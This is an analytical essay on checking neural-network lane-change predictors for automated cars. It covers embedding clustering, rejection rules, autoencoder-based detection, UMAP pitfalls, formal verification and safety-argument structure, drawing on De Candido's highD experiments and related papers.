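De Candido trained ten designs on the 21,854 windows from highD, keeping a fifth of the windows for testing. One design is a plain fully connected network. Six are convolutional networks (CNNs), which slide short filters along the time axis. Three of these are "multi-channel" versions that process each of the ten input quantities separately before combining them. Two designs, the LSTM and the GRU, are recurrent networks, which process the window one time step at a time. The last is a transformer, which uses attention to relate the time steps to each other. Accuracy on the seven classes ranged from 87.29 per cent for CNN-II to 92.48 per cent for the GRU.

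The clustering differed much more. De Candido ran k-means with every number of clusters from 2 to 21. For most designs the index peaked at around seven clusters, the number of classes. The recurrent networks had the highest values there, followed closely by the transformer. The multi-channel networks had low values throughout and no peak at seven, although their accuracies, between 89.78 and 91.30 per cent, were as good as those of most other designs.

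Despite this result, the multi-channel networks may still separate the classes internally. k-means draws its boundaries halfway between centres and works best on round groups of similar size, so it will split a class that forms a long strip. De Candido concedes that the algorithm may not suit these embeddings. The five-neighbour classifier's accuracy supports this explanation, since it still classified 85 to 88 per cent of windows correctly on the multi-channel networks. Most windows therefore have neighbours of their own class, even if the class is not compact.

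The other half of the method is a visual check, in which De Candido projects the embeddings onto a plane with UMAP (Uniform Manifold Approximation and Projection) and colours the points by class. UMAP tries to keep each point near its original neighbours. An embedding counts as meaningful if similar classes lie close together and different ones lie apart. Above all, R1 and L1, the last two seconds before a change to the right or left, should not mix.

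In the plot for CNN-I, the windows from the last four seconds before a lane change form four separate groups. The windows from six to four seconds before a change, L3 and R3, overlap with lane keeping, as expected, because a driver who will pull out in five seconds is usually still in the middle of the lane and not yet moving sideways. The two cars behind slow lorries presented the same difficulty, and no better embedding can remove it if the inputs are the same. The plot helps an engineer see that CNN-I has difficulty mainly where the traffic itself is ambiguous. However, a table of predicted against true classes would show the same confusion, so this finding does not require embeddings.

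### Training for compact clusters

De Candido considers compact clusters desirable and changes the training to encourage them. The new loss is

L = L_ce + α · ½ Σ ‖feat(X_m) − h_m‖²,

where L_ce is the classification loss as before, feat(X_m) is the embedding of training window m, and h_m is the nearest of seven cluster centres. The weight α is 0.1 for three of the designs and 1 for the rest. In each epoch, or pass through the training data, the optimiser updates the network, assigns every window to its nearest centre, and moves each centre to the average of its windows. The added term ignores the labels. It pulls a window towards the closest centre even if most windows around that centre belong to another class, and only L_ce works against such mistakes.

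Training stops when the loss on held-out data has not improved for 20 epochs. The table gives average accuracies and stopping times.

| Design | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, clustering-friendly training | Epochs, ordinary | Epochs, clustering-friendly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 88.68% | 85.86% | 72 | 22 |
| CNN-I | 90.41% | 84.64% | 111 | 22 |
| CNN-II | 87.29% | 90.86% | 90 | 226 |
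| CNN-III | 90.15% | 91.12% | 126 | 342 |
| CNN-I multi-channel | 91.30% | 84.60% | 279 | 105 |
| CNN-II multi-channel | 90.54% | 85.71% | 290 | 283 |
| CNN-III multi-channel | 89.78% | 89.68% | 290 | 698 |
| LSTM | 91.29% | 91.05% | 130 | 241 |
| GRU | 92.48% | 88.96% | 152 | 97 |
| Transformer | 90.41% | 90.38% | 74 | 175 |

The index at seven clusters rose for every design except the GRU, which had started high. The multi-channel networks went from the worst clustering to the best.

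The stopping times suggest that the lost accuracy came from poor training, although De Candido interprets it as a trade-off for interpretability. The five designs that stopped earlier than before all lost between 2.8 and 6.7 points. Of the five that trained for longer, none lost more than a quarter of a point, and CNN-II gained 3.6. CNN-I stopped at epoch 22 with a patience of 20 epochs, so it had stopped improving almost at once. De Candido also reports that training diverged in such cases and depended heavily on the starting values. Better settings might therefore recover much of the loss.

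### Is a trained-for index still evidence?

Ordinary training does not explicitly reward compact clusters, so their appearance may reveal something about how the network has organised traffic. If the loss does reward compactness, a high clustering index may show little more than that the optimisation succeeded.

After ordinary training, the multi-channel version of CNN-I was among the worst designs by the index, with an accuracy of 91.30 per cent. After clustering-friendly training, it was among the best by the index, but its accuracy fell to 84.60 per cent. An engineer who used the index to choose between the two networks would have picked the one that makes nearly twice as many mistakes.

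Compact clusters may even contain no information beyond the network's predictions. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran, 2022) describes a construction that works for any classifier. Extra layers turn the network's decision into a vector with a 1 for the chosen class and 0 everywhere else, and this vector becomes the new embedding. Every decision stays the same, including the wrong ones, but for the lane-change task all embeddings now lie on at most seven points. If the network uses all seven classes, k-means finds exactly these points. The index can then be computed from the predictions alone, and the engineer has already tested those.

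Ordinary training produces a milder version of this. If training continues after a network has stopped making errors on its training data, the embeddings of each class tend to shrink towards a single point, an effect known as neural collapse. *Towards Demystifying the Generalization Behaviors When Neural Collapse Emerges* (2023) recounts that the researchers who discovered the effect saw test accuracy and robustness improve at the same time, although nobody had rigorously explained why. That is the best evidence in favour of compact clusters. However, Hui and colleagues found that the collapse occurred on training images but not on test images, and *On the Implicit Bias Towards Minimal Depth of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) cites evidence that it occurs even when the training labels are random, in which case the network learns nothing that carries over to new data.

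The random-label objection does not apply to De Candido's check, because the check uses unseen windows and compares the clusters with the true classes. A network that had only memorised random labels would get an index near zero, so a high index on test data shows that the network has learned something about the classes. It is less clear how much the index adds to the evidence from accuracy on the same data, and the decorative construction shows that in some cases it adds nothing.

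Another defence of compactness is that it is useful in itself, whatever it proves. De Candido argues that people can interpret compact clusters more easily and that engineers can use them to catch doubtful outputs. Engineers can test the second benefit with a measure other than the index.

### Rejecting doubtful outputs

The rejection rule runs while the network is in use and needs no retraining:

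1. Let the network classify the window.
2. Find the cluster centre nearest to the window's embedding, and look up that cluster's class.
3. Accept the output if the two classes agree and the embedding lies within a distance r of the centre. Otherwise reject it.

De Candido tries two versions. The Euclidean version uses ordinary distance and the k-means centres of the training data, and gives each cluster the class that most of its windows belong to. The Mahalanobis version uses the average embedding of each class as a centre, and gives less weight to distance in directions where the embeddings vary widely. In the main experiment, r is infinite, so only disagreement leads to rejection.

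The Euclidean version of the rule raised accuracy on the accepted outputs in every case, but it sometimes rejected far too many correct ones. For the ordinary CNN-II multi-channel network, accuracy rose from 90.54 to 93.28 per cent, while the rule rejected 52.97 per cent of the windows, the highest share in the experiment. Out of every 100 windows, the network had misclassified about nine. The rule removed about six of these errors by rejecting 53 outputs, so nearly nine in ten rejected outputs were correct.

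The F1 score of the same network fell from 90.50 to 67.34 per cent. F1 combines precision, the share of a class's outputs that are right, with recall, the share of the class's windows that the network finds. De Candido averages it over the seven classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. The clustering can explain the fall. When k-means splits one class over several clusters, another class may have no cluster in which it is the majority. The rule then rejects every output of that class, including the correct ones, and the class's F1 drops to zero. Five classes at 94 per cent and two at zero would average 67 per cent. If L1 were one of the two, the automated car would never receive a warning in the last two seconds before a vehicle moved left, and the accuracy figure would not show this.

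The Mahalanobis version guarantees that each class has its own centre. On the same network, it rejected only 9.68 per cent of windows and achieved almost the same accuracy, with an F1 of 92.48 per cent.

Clustering-friendly training makes the Euclidean rule less wasteful for most designs. It worked well for CNN-II in combination with the Mahalanobis rule, giving 93.28 per cent accuracy with 5.46 per cent of windows rejected, compared with 89.82 and 7.03 per cent after ordinary training. It did not work well for CNN-I, which reached 89.62 per cent with the better of the two rules after rejecting 9 per cent of windows, while the ordinarily trained network reached 90.41 per cent without rejecting any. The GRU with ordinary training had the highest accuracy at a low rejection rate, at 93.96 per cent with about 3 per cent rejected, and more than half of those rejections were errors.

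De Candido also varied r. For several designs, the outputs became more reliable, as expected, as r shrank and only embeddings close to a centre remained. With the Euclidean rule, some designs approached 100 per cent accuracy once almost everything was rejected. But for the clustering-friendly GRU, the embeddings closest to the centres were less reliable than those a little further out, so a window can lie in the middle of a compact cluster and still belong to a different class.

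A rejection is useful only if the rest of the car can handle a missing prediction, perhaps by leaving a larger gap. An engineer would therefore need to consider each class's rejection rate when setting r, and check whether rejections cluster within a few seconds, since one missing prediction is easier to handle than twenty in a row.

### Detecting unfamiliar traffic

The distance limit might also catch situations that the checks on the data miss. A motorcyclist riding between two lanes, who appears in neither dataset, might produce an embedding far from all seven centres. The rule would then reject the output even if nobody had thought of motorcyclists in advance. But De Candido tested the rule on windows from highD, where all the traffic was familiar. A harder test would be to train on highD and count how many NGSIM windows the rule rejects, since networks trained on the German highD recordings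 mostly fail on the American NGSIM ones.

Research on images suggests that compact clusters have mixed effects. Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, measured how far the embeddings in different layers of an image classifier had collapsed into compact clusters. Layers with more collapse were better at detecting images of unfamiliar classes (a correlation of 0.77) but worse as a basis for learning those classes (−0.60). Hui and colleagues had also found that more collapse can make features less useful for a new task. Compact clusters might therefore be a disadvantage when a developer moves a network to another country, although transferring to new classes is harder than recognising the same seven manoeuvres in different traffic. Harun and colleagues avoid this trade-off by keeping the features varied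 in the earlier layers and forcing them to collapse in a later part of the network, which they use for detection.

Ray (2026), in *Don't Collapse Your Features*, found the opposite effect on detection. The experiment used center loss, which resembles De Candido's added term but pulls each example towards the centre of its own labelled class. Detection was measured by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar image gets a higher alarm score than a familiar one. Center loss raised accuracy from 93.11 to 93.40 per cent but lowered the average AUROC from 0.9483 to 0.9366. That drop is smaller than the spread across five random starts with center loss (0.9209 to 0.9448), and Ray ran the version without it only once.

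The question remains unsettled, and papers differ even in how they report earlier findings. Harun and colleagues cite work by Haas and colleagues as evidence that collapse helps to separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) cites Haas and colleagues for the finding that representations close to collapse do harm. It also reports that a related loss of variety in the features is particularly severe in networks trained on a single narrow domain. A network trained only on motorway trajectories is probably a good example.

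Embeddings can miss unfamiliar inputs because the network is trained only to separate the seven classes and may not keep information that doesn't help with that. If the motorcyclist holds a steady course, the embedding may look like ordinary lane keeping. Ray's results fit this concern, since detection got worse when the detector used features from a late layer without any from an earlier one. The distance measure also matters. In the same experiments, a standard Mahalanobis detector on an ordinary network reached an average AUROC of 0.679, where guessing gives 0.5, while a detector using nearest neighbours reached 0.897. Good results on photographs don't establish that a similar distance rule will work on lane-change data.

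### Can the plots mislead?

De Candido also uses the UMAP plots to argue that clustering-friendly training made the clusters more compact, but such plots are poor evidence of compactness. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) prove in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* that any dataset with clear clusters has an "impostor" with almost no clusters that yields exactly the same plots under t-SNE, an older relative of UMAP.

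Adding the same constant to every squared distance leaves t-SNE's output unchanged. Suppose points are at distance 1 within a group and 3 between groups, so that the squared distances are 1 and 9. Adding 1,000 gives 1,001 and 1,009, or distances of about 31.6 and 31.8. Points in different groups are now barely farther apart than points in the same group, but the plot still shows the groups as clearly as before.

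t-SNE can also hide outliers, which are the cases that interest a safety engineer. Bergam and colleagues prove that a t-SNE plot cannot place one point extremely far from the rest, however far away it is in the original data. In a sample of 5,050 financial records with 50 cases of fraud, t-SNE mixed the frauds in with the other records, while principal component analysis, a simpler linear projection, kept most of them apart. The proofs do not cover UMAP, but in preliminary experiments UMAP also produced nearly the same clusters for a real dataset and its impostor.

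Repeating the projection is not a sufficient check. In *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles*, Nylund, Correll and Padilla (2026) ran UMAP up to 1,000 times on each of 31 datasets. On one dataset, the number of visible clusters changed from run to run. On another, a plain round cloud of random points, the runs were almost identical, but the dense and thin patches they showed were only noise. They suggest adding a little noise to the data before each run and plotting the median position of every point. Adding 1 or 5 per cent noise reduced the false patterns with little loss of quality on average.

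Biologists use the same plots to sort cells by gene activity, and have argued about them for years. Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, called such plots counter-productive even for exploring data. They forced their data into the outline of an elephant, which preserved distances about as well as UMAP or t-SNE did. Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reproduced this result but objected that distances are the wrong thing to measure. In the UMAP and t-SNE plots, a cell's neighbours indicated its type correctly over 90 per cent of the time, even though most of them were not its neighbours in the original data. In the elephant, the figure was less than 62 per cent.

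Lause and colleagues conclude that the plots are good for forming hypotheses, which one must then check in the full data. *On UMAP's true loss function* (2021) gives similar advice. People often skip this check, according to *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025), which found scientists using such plots to confirm ideas as well as to find them.

By this standard, De Candido's reading that L3, R3 and lane keeping overlap holds up. It is a claim about neighbours, k-means found the same confusion in the full embeddings, and the way people drive gives good reason to expect it. The other reading, that the clusters became more compact, is about distances, for which the plots are weak evidence. The rise in the adjusted Rand index supports it only partly, because the index measures how well clusters match classes, not how tight they are. Hui and colleagues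 use a more direct measure, the average squared distance of embeddings from their class centre divided by the spread of the class centres. An engineer could compute this for the lane-change network in a few lines of code, along with the distance between R1 and L1.

### Looking for concepts

An engineer can also check whether individual features correspond to something a driver would recognise. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) does this for a network that handles the whole driving task. It groups 258 learned features by how strongly their activations correlate. A correlation threshold of 0.35 gives four main clusters, which correspond to driving straight ahead at high speed, standing or moving slowly straight ahead, waiting to turn left, and waiting to turn right. In each cluster, the 50 scenes with the strongest activation all share one intended direction.

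The groups are fairly stable when the grouping method changes. At a stricter threshold of 0.40, all four remain and keep between 67 and 85 per cent of their features, and another clustering algorithm largely reproduces them. At 0.20, however, 238 of the 258 features merge into a single group that mixes different kinds of driving. The scenes that activate this group most strongly also all share one direction, straight ahead. A group can therefore score perfectly on this measure even though *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* itself judges it too coarse to interpret. Looking only at the 50 scenes with the strongest activation also leaves out the many scenes in which the features are weakly active, where a misleading concept would be easiest to spot.

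Even a close match between features and a concept is only a correlation, and the network may not use the concept to produce its output. The same doubt applies to heat maps, which De Candido lists among the common ways of explaining a network. They highlight the parts of an input that may have influenced a decision. The doubt is easier to settle for a network that predicts lane changes than for one that processes camera images, because the lane-change input consists of ten quantities with known meanings. If an engineer believes that a group of features represents a slow vehicle ahead, they can set those features to zero and see whether the network predicts fewer lane changes to the left. They can also increase the gap ahead in the input, keep the other inputs fixed, and check whether the features change.

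## What can the design of the algorithm contribute?

An engineer who examines the features of a finished network has to work out what the numbers stand for. The engineer can avoid some of this work by choosing a design in which certain intermediate numbers have a known meaning from the start. Small decision trees go furthest, because a person can read every test in them. A network that turns camera images straight into steering commands is at the other extreme. De Candido proposes a lane-change detector between the two, in which neural networks compute three numbers and a few written rules turn them into a decision.

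### Three autoencoders and a set of rules

The networks are autoencoders, which learn to reproduce their own input. An encoder compresses the input into a few numbers, and a decoder approximately rebuilds the input from them. Because these numbers cannot hold all the information in the input, the network has to rely on regularities in its training data. It should therefore reproduce similar data well and other data badly, so engineers often use the reconstruction error, the squared difference between input and output, to detect anomalies.

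De Candido trains three autoencoders on highD data, one each for left lane changes, right lane changes and lane keeping. The input covers one second of driving, or 25 time steps, and consists of five quantities that describe the tracked vehicle's own motion and its place in the lane. (The dissertation lists six such quantities but gives the input size as five.) Each autoencoder compresses these 125 numbers to ten in its middle layer. The input does not include the distances to other vehicles, so the detector cannot use a slow lorry ahead to predict a lane change and can detect one only after the driver starts to move over.

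For a window X, the left-change autoencoder f_left has the error

ε_left = ‖X − f_left(X)‖²,

and the other two errors, ε_right and ε_keep, follow the same formula. The detector also computes δ_keep, the change in ε_keep since the previous window. It compares these values with four thresholds, τ_left, τ_right, τ_keep and τ_δ:

1. Output "left" if ε_left < τ_left and ε_right ≥ τ_right, provided that ε_keep ≥ τ_keep or δ_keep ≥ τ_δ.
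2. Output "right" if ε_right < τ_right and ε_left ≥ τ_left, with the same proviso.
3. Otherwise output "keep".

Roughly, a second of driving counts as a left change if the left-change autoencoder can reproduce it and the other two cannot. In ordinary driving, all three autoencoders have small errors, because the lane-change recordings start four seconds before the change, when most vehicles are still going straight.

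One of De Candido's examples is an eight-second recording that ends as a vehicle crosses into the lane to its left. The output is "keep" at first. The right-change autoencoder's error then rises above its threshold of 0.000223, earlier than the lane-keeping autoencoder's error does. The left-change autoencoder's error stays below 0.000272. The first rule takes effect 3.5 seconds before the vehicle crosses the marking and changes the output to "left". The three networks De Candido uses for comparison, an LSTM, a GRU and a convolutional network, all react later in this example.

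An engineer can explain this output completely in terms of the three errors. In another example, the GRU predicts a right change, returns to "keep" and then predicts the change again, and no rule explains why. But the explanation of the detector's output stops at the errors. De Candido calls the algorithm "fully interpretable", which is true only of the rules, since each autoencoder is an ordinary neural network. An error is a sum over five quantities and 25 time steps, so the engineer can still split it into its parts and see, for instance, that most of it came from the sideways speed.

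### What a reader can find in the rules

An engineer can look for mistakes in written rules without running any tests. De Candido's dissertation contains an example in its thresholds, which are 0.0000593 for τ_keep and −0.000075 for τ_δ. In quiet lane keeping, ε_keep stays between 0 and 0.0000593, so it cannot fall by more than 0.0000593 from one window to the next. δ_keep therefore stays above τ_δ, and the proviso in the first two rules, which should detect a departure from lane keeping, holds even when nothing is happening. The lane-keeping autoencoder would then have almost no influence on the output.

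The minus sign is probably a misprint. De Candido sets this threshold at the mean plus three standard deviations, and the changes should average about zero, so the threshold should be positive. But an engineer who copied the printed value into a car's software would disable a third of the design, and a reviewer could notice this by calculating the threshold by hand.

The third rule has a more serious weakness.

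| Error of left-change autoencoder | Error of right-change autoencoder | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Low | High | "Left", if the proviso holds |
| High | Low | "Right", if the proviso holds |
| Low | Low | "Keep" |
| High | High | "Keep" |

Suppose a car skids, and none of the three autoencoders can reproduce its motion. All three errors are high, and the detector outputs "keep", as it does for a car driving normally in its lane. The detector has already computed the errors that would justify a warning, but its rules do not use them. An engineer could add a fourth output, "unknown", which would serve the same purpose as the rejection rules for embeddings.

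### Accuracy and warning time

De Candido tested the detector on the last four seconds before each manoeuvre. A detection counts as reliable if the output does not change between the first warning and the lane change. The first version in the table takes its thresholds from the mean and standard deviation of the errors. For the second, De Candido searched for values of τ_left and τ_right that gave good results on separate validation data. The third uses the same two values but does not use the lane-keeping autoencoder.

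| Method | F1 score | Left changes: average warning time | Left changes: reliable | Right changes: average warning time | Right changes: reliable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 99.62% | 3.04 s | 99.77% | 3.03 s | 99.60% |
| GRU | 99.59% | 3.04 s | 99.32% | 3.03 s | 99.60% |
| Convolutional network | 99.68% | 3.04 s | 100% | 3.04 s | 100% |
| Detector, statistical thresholds | 89.30% | 3.00 s | 96.38% | 2.75 s | 80.08% |
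| Detector, searched thresholds | 95.02% | 2.97 s | 95.02% | 2.84 s | 90.54% |
| Detector without lane-keeping autoencoder | 95.46% | 3.00 s | 94.80% | 2.87 s | 90.34% |

The recordings were too short to show much difference in warning times, which are almost equal. Four seconds of data contain 76 one-second windows, so at 25 windows per second the longest possible warning time is 3.04 seconds. The comparison networks reach this limit or come within a hundredth of a second of it, so they might have warned earlier with longer recordings. The error rates differ much more. The convolutional network misclassifies 0.32 per cent of the windows and the detector with searched thresholds 5.13 per cent, sixteen times as many. That detector gives no reliable warning for nearly one in ten right changes.

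De Candido also tested the detector on eight-second recordings, varying one threshold, apparently τ_keep. With a low value, even a slight drift satisfies the proviso. The detector then warns on average 3.51 seconds before left changes and 3.15 seconds before right changes, but only about 73 per cent of the detections are reliable. With a high value, 94.4 per cent of left changes and 96 per cent of right changes are reliably detected, but the warnings come later. The LSTM beats the detector's best figures for both warning time and reliability, with 3.78 seconds and 97.06 per cent for left changes and 3.53 seconds and 96.58 per cent for right changes.

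De Candido argues that the detector has an advantage over the LSTM because an engineer can adjust it directly to meet requirements. This seems too strong, since a classification network computes a score for each class, and an engineer could require a minimum score before the car acts on a warning. The detector's thresholds do have a clearer meaning, though, and an engineer can see the trade-offs of a particular choice. On the validation data, warning at least 2.9 seconds before right changes required a τ_left below about 0.000205, while the same warning time for left changes required a τ_left above that value. De Candido chose 0.000272, which gave a high F1 score and favoured left changes. An engineer can state this preference in the safety argument, where a reviewer can challenge it.

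None of these figures measures how often false alarms occur on the road. The reliability figure covers only vehicles that did change lanes, and the F1 score counts windows. Since 25 windows arrive every second, one false "left" per thousand lane-keeping windows would mean one every 40 seconds for each tracked vehicle, if the errors were spread evenly. A limit of one false alarm per hour would allow one in 90,000 windows.

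### Do autoencoders fail on unfamiliar data?

The detector depends on the assumption that an autoencoder poorly reproduces kinds of input it was not trained on. *An Introduction to Autoencoders* (2022) illustrates this with a network trained on 60,000 images of handwritten digits. The test set contains 10,000 more digits and one picture of a shoe, and the shoe has the largest reconstruction error.

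*Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) shows that the assumption can fail badly. Its proof concerns linear autoencoders, which project the data onto a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent. Suppose every training point has two equal coordinates, such as (1, 1) or (2, 2). The best linear autoencoder whose middle layer holds one number projects each point onto this diagonal. It reproduces (1000, 1000) without error, even though that point is far from all the training data.

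Nonlinear networks can behave the same way. Many of them use the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Beyond the edge of the training data, the neurons may stop switching between these two states, and the network is linear there. Bouman and Heskes also found failures on images. They trained an autoencoder on the digits 4, 5 and 7 and searched for other images that it reproduced well. One of these resembled none of the three digits, yet its error was 0.014, while the lowest error on any training image was 8.47. Whether the problem occurred depended on the chosen digits and the random starting values, and it sometimes disappeared after one pass through the training data and returned after the next.

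A linear autoencoder trained on left lane changes could reproduce right changes nearly as well, which would make the detector useless. The recordings of left changes range from driving straight ahead to moving left, and the line between these two, extended beyond driving straight ahead, leads to moving right. De Candido's autoencoders evidently do not behave like this, since the F1 score is 95 per cent.

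These results support the assumption only for the three manoeuvres in highD, but that may be enough for telling left from right. The detector needs each lane-change autoencoder to fail on changes in the other direction, and labelled recordings can show whether it does. A fourth output for unknown traffic would need a much stronger assumption, that all three autoencoders fail on motion that nobody has recorded. Bouman and Heskes did not test any driving data, but their results give no reason to expect such consistent failure. They recommend searching for unfamiliar inputs with a low error before relying on an autoencoder. They could search a grid because their middle layer had two numbers. The lane-change detector has ten, so a grid with ten values per number would have ten billion points, and an engineer would have to use an optimiser instead.

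### Proving a property

*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) describes formal verification as determining whether ψ(f(x)) holds for every x in 𝒳, where f is the network, 𝒳 is a set of inputs and ψ is a property of the output. The verification tool searches for a counterexample and proves the property if it can rule one out.

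For the seven-class lane-change networks, x₀ could be a recorded window that the network classifies as lane keeping. The set 𝒳 would contain every window that differs from x₀ only in the distance to the vehicle ahead, by at most one metre at each time step. The property ψ is that lane keeping still has the highest of the seven scores. A proof would show that no measurement error of up to one metre in this distance can turn this window into a false alarm.

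The tools compute bounds on the output. Suppose two inputs x₁ and x₂ lie between −1 and 1, one layer computes y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂, and the next computes z = y₁ + y₂. The simplest method computes one interval per number. It bounds y₁ and y₂ between −2 and 2, and therefore z between −4 and 4. But z = 2x₁, which lies between −2 and 2, so z is always below 3 and this method cannot prove it. Better methods express their bounds in terms of the original inputs and give the exact range in this example. If the bounds are still too loose, a tool can split the problem into cases, for example according to whether a ReLU neuron's input is positive or negative, and bound each case separately. The number of cases can grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

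An annual competition measures the progress of verification tools. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reports these results for the winning tool, α,β-CROWN.

| Networks | Parameters per network | Properties | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, for avoiding aircraft collisions | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
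| Remaining life of aircraft parts, from sensor readings over time | 60,000 to 262,000 | 62 | 39 | 23 | 0 |
| VGG16, for classifying images | 138 million | 18 | 17 | 1 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 125 | 0 | 75 |

The networks for aircraft parts are the most similar to the lane-change task. Their input is a time series of 400 to 800 numbers, compared with 500 for the lane-change networks. Six of the seven tools decided all 62 properties, so similar proofs for a convolutional lane-change network look feasible. But the robustness properties for the aircraft parts vary only 2 to 16 of the input numbers, while the example above varies 50. The difficulty also depends on the type of network. The transformers are much smaller than VGG16, yet more than a third of their properties were still undecided at the time limit of 100 seconds. The competition's overview lists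 no recurrent networks such as the LSTM and the GRU.

An engineer who wants proofs should consider ease of verification when choosing the design. De Candido notes that most verification methods focus on ReLU networks because these are easier to analyse. However, Bouman and Heskes found that autoencoders with ReLU are especially prone to reproducing unfamiliar data, and that those with the older sigmoid function are less so. In the lane-change detector, ReLU would make proofs easier but may make the reconstruction errors less trustworthy.

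Proofs about the whole detector would also have to cover three networks and their squared errors together. For example, one might want to prove that the output is never "right" while the vehicle is moving quickly to the left. Until recently, the standard language of the verification competition VNN-COMP could not express properties of several networks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports that a new version released in 2026 allows several networks and nonlinear operations.

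Verification tools can be wrong. The 2025 competition included a set of 50 properties that were false by design, each with a hidden counterexample, but two tools reported proofs, one for 12 of the properties and the other for 18. Rounding is another source of error. Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that violated a property on one computer but not on another, and Ladner and colleagues note that many verification methods implicitly assume exact arithmetic, which computers don't perform. A careful engineer would check a proof with a second tool and require a margin larger than any rounding error.

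A correct proof covers only the stated inputs. The proof in the example covers windows close to one recorded window, so even thousands of such proofs would not cover traffic unlike any of the recordings. The engineer also needs tests to find out whether "keep" was the right answer for x₀.

### A checker around the learned function

A safety envelope limits what the car can do when the learned function is wrong. In one scheme, responsibility-sensitive safety, a conventional program checks each planned action against rules for safe distances and right of way. De Candido points out that engineers usually write this program with traditional methods, so they can validate it with traditional methods.

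A following-distance rule might require the car to leave enough room to stop safely if the vehicle in front brakes hard. Suppose both are travelling at 30 metres per second, the vehicle in front brakes at 8 m/s², and the car starts braking half a second later at 6 m/s². The car travels 15 metres before it brakes and 75 metres while braking, and the vehicle in front takes 56 metres to stop, so the gap must be at least 34 metres. Anyone can check this calculation, but it doesn't show whether 6 m/s² is realistic on a wet road.

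Suppose a vehicle from the next lane pulls in 20 metres ahead of the car. The car is not at fault, but the gap is too short, and the checker can only make the car slow down. A good prediction three seconds earlier would have given the car time to open the gap gently. If the lane-change function missed every such manoeuvre, the checker might still prevent every collision, but the car would often brake hard. The absence of collisions would then be evidence for the checker and the brakes, but not for the predictions. False alarms are harder to contain. If the car brakes for a vehicle that stays in its lane, the distance ahead increases, so a rule about that distance allows the braking even if the driver behind does not expect it.

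In safety argument templates written for the British defence laboratory Dstl, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) divide the checker into three guards, which monitor the environment, the health of the system and its behaviour. For the lane-change function, the first might check that the car is still on a motorway in daylight, the second that the sensors are working, and the third that the planned action is safe. The templates also cover recovery actions, and they require a separate justification for the claim that the guards are sufficient together. That claim would fail, for example, if all the guards relied on the tracking software's list of vehicles and the software missed one.

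## How are the results joined in one safety argument, and what do missing requirements do to it?

The results of the checks on data, features and design are hard to combine. A classifier distinguishes German from American traffic 97 per cent of the time, a clustering index is high, and a proof rules out one kind of false alarm near one recorded window. None of these results is a claim about safety, so the safety argument has to connect them to one. It can use them as complementary or corroborating evidence. Complementary evidence covers different causes of failure, and the claim needs every piece of it. Corroborating evidence consists of several pieces that would each give the same claim some support alone.

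### Two claim trees

Engineers often draw a safety argument as a tree in the Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a standard set of symbols. The main claim is at the top, narrower claims branch off below it, and the evidence is at the ends. Paterson and colleagues draw their argument about data in this way. Adapted to the lane-change network, it is complementary:

```
The recordings are good enough to train and test the network
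  |-- They come from roads and sensors like those in use
  |-- They include every required traffic condition
  |-- Their measurements and labels are accurate enough
  |-- They contain enough examples of each class
(the claim needs all four)
```

The claim fails if any branch of the argument fails. Accurate labels and balanced classes do not make up for data that lacks traffic jams or was recorded in the wrong country.

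For the final verification of a network, Paterson and colleagues place tests and formal proofs below the same requirement. This gives a corroborating tree:

```
An error of up to 1 m in the distance ahead does not change the output
  |-- Tests: the output stayed the same on windows with added errors
  |-- Proofs: the output cannot change near selected windows
(each supports the claim alone)
```

If a reviewer rejects the proofs, perhaps because the tool has a bug, the tests still support the claim. But a single valid counterexample from the verification tool refutes the claim, however many tests the network has passed. Tests try a few errors on many windows, while proofs cover every error on a few windows. Paterson and colleagues therefore also require the engineer to show that the formally stated property captures what the requirement means, and that verification is independent of development.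 The second piece of evidence adds less if both could be wrong for the same reason.

"Validation by diversity" mostly produces complementary evidence. De Candido concludes that an argument can be stronger the more aspects of a learned function it considers. This is true insofar as each new check closes a gap. But a new branch of the argument doesn't support the other branches, and it must hold too. It is therefore a mistake to count three passed checks as three separate confirmations that the network is safe, because each check supports a different part of the argument.

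### Five causes of failure and three kinds of check

An engineer can see which gaps remain by listing possible causes of failure and marking which checks would reveal them. In the table, "found" means the check normally reveals the cause, and "partly found" means it does so only under favourable conditions.

| Cause of failure | Checks on data | Checks on features | Checks on design |
|---|---|---|---|
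| New country | Found | Partly found | Missed |
| Wrong labels | Partly found | Partly found | Missed |
| Overlapping classes | Missed | Found | Partly found |
| Changed sensor | Partly found | Partly found | Partly found |
| Misleading feature | Missed | Partly found | Partly found |

The two-sample tests easily detect a change to a new country, but they need traffic recorded there. The distance limit on embeddings might reject unfamiliar windows, but De Candido tested it only on familiar traffic. In the lane-change detector, all three autoencoder errors may rise, in which case the rules output "keep".

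Rechecking a sample of the labels can find isolated mistakes. De Candido also suggests examining the windows that the rejection rule discards, since some may be mislabeled. Both checks can miss a consistent fault, such as software that records every lane change half a second late. The engineer sets the detector's thresholds using the same labels, so reading the rules does not reveal the delay either.

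Embeddings can show overlapping classes directly, but the result depends on the network. In CNN-I, mainly the early windows overlap with lane keeping. De Candido's plot for the multi-channel version of CNN-II has three groups: left changes, right changes, and a mix of all the classes that includes windows from the last seconds before a lane change. An engineer can see part of the problem in the detector's three errors, which all stay low until the driver starts to move over.

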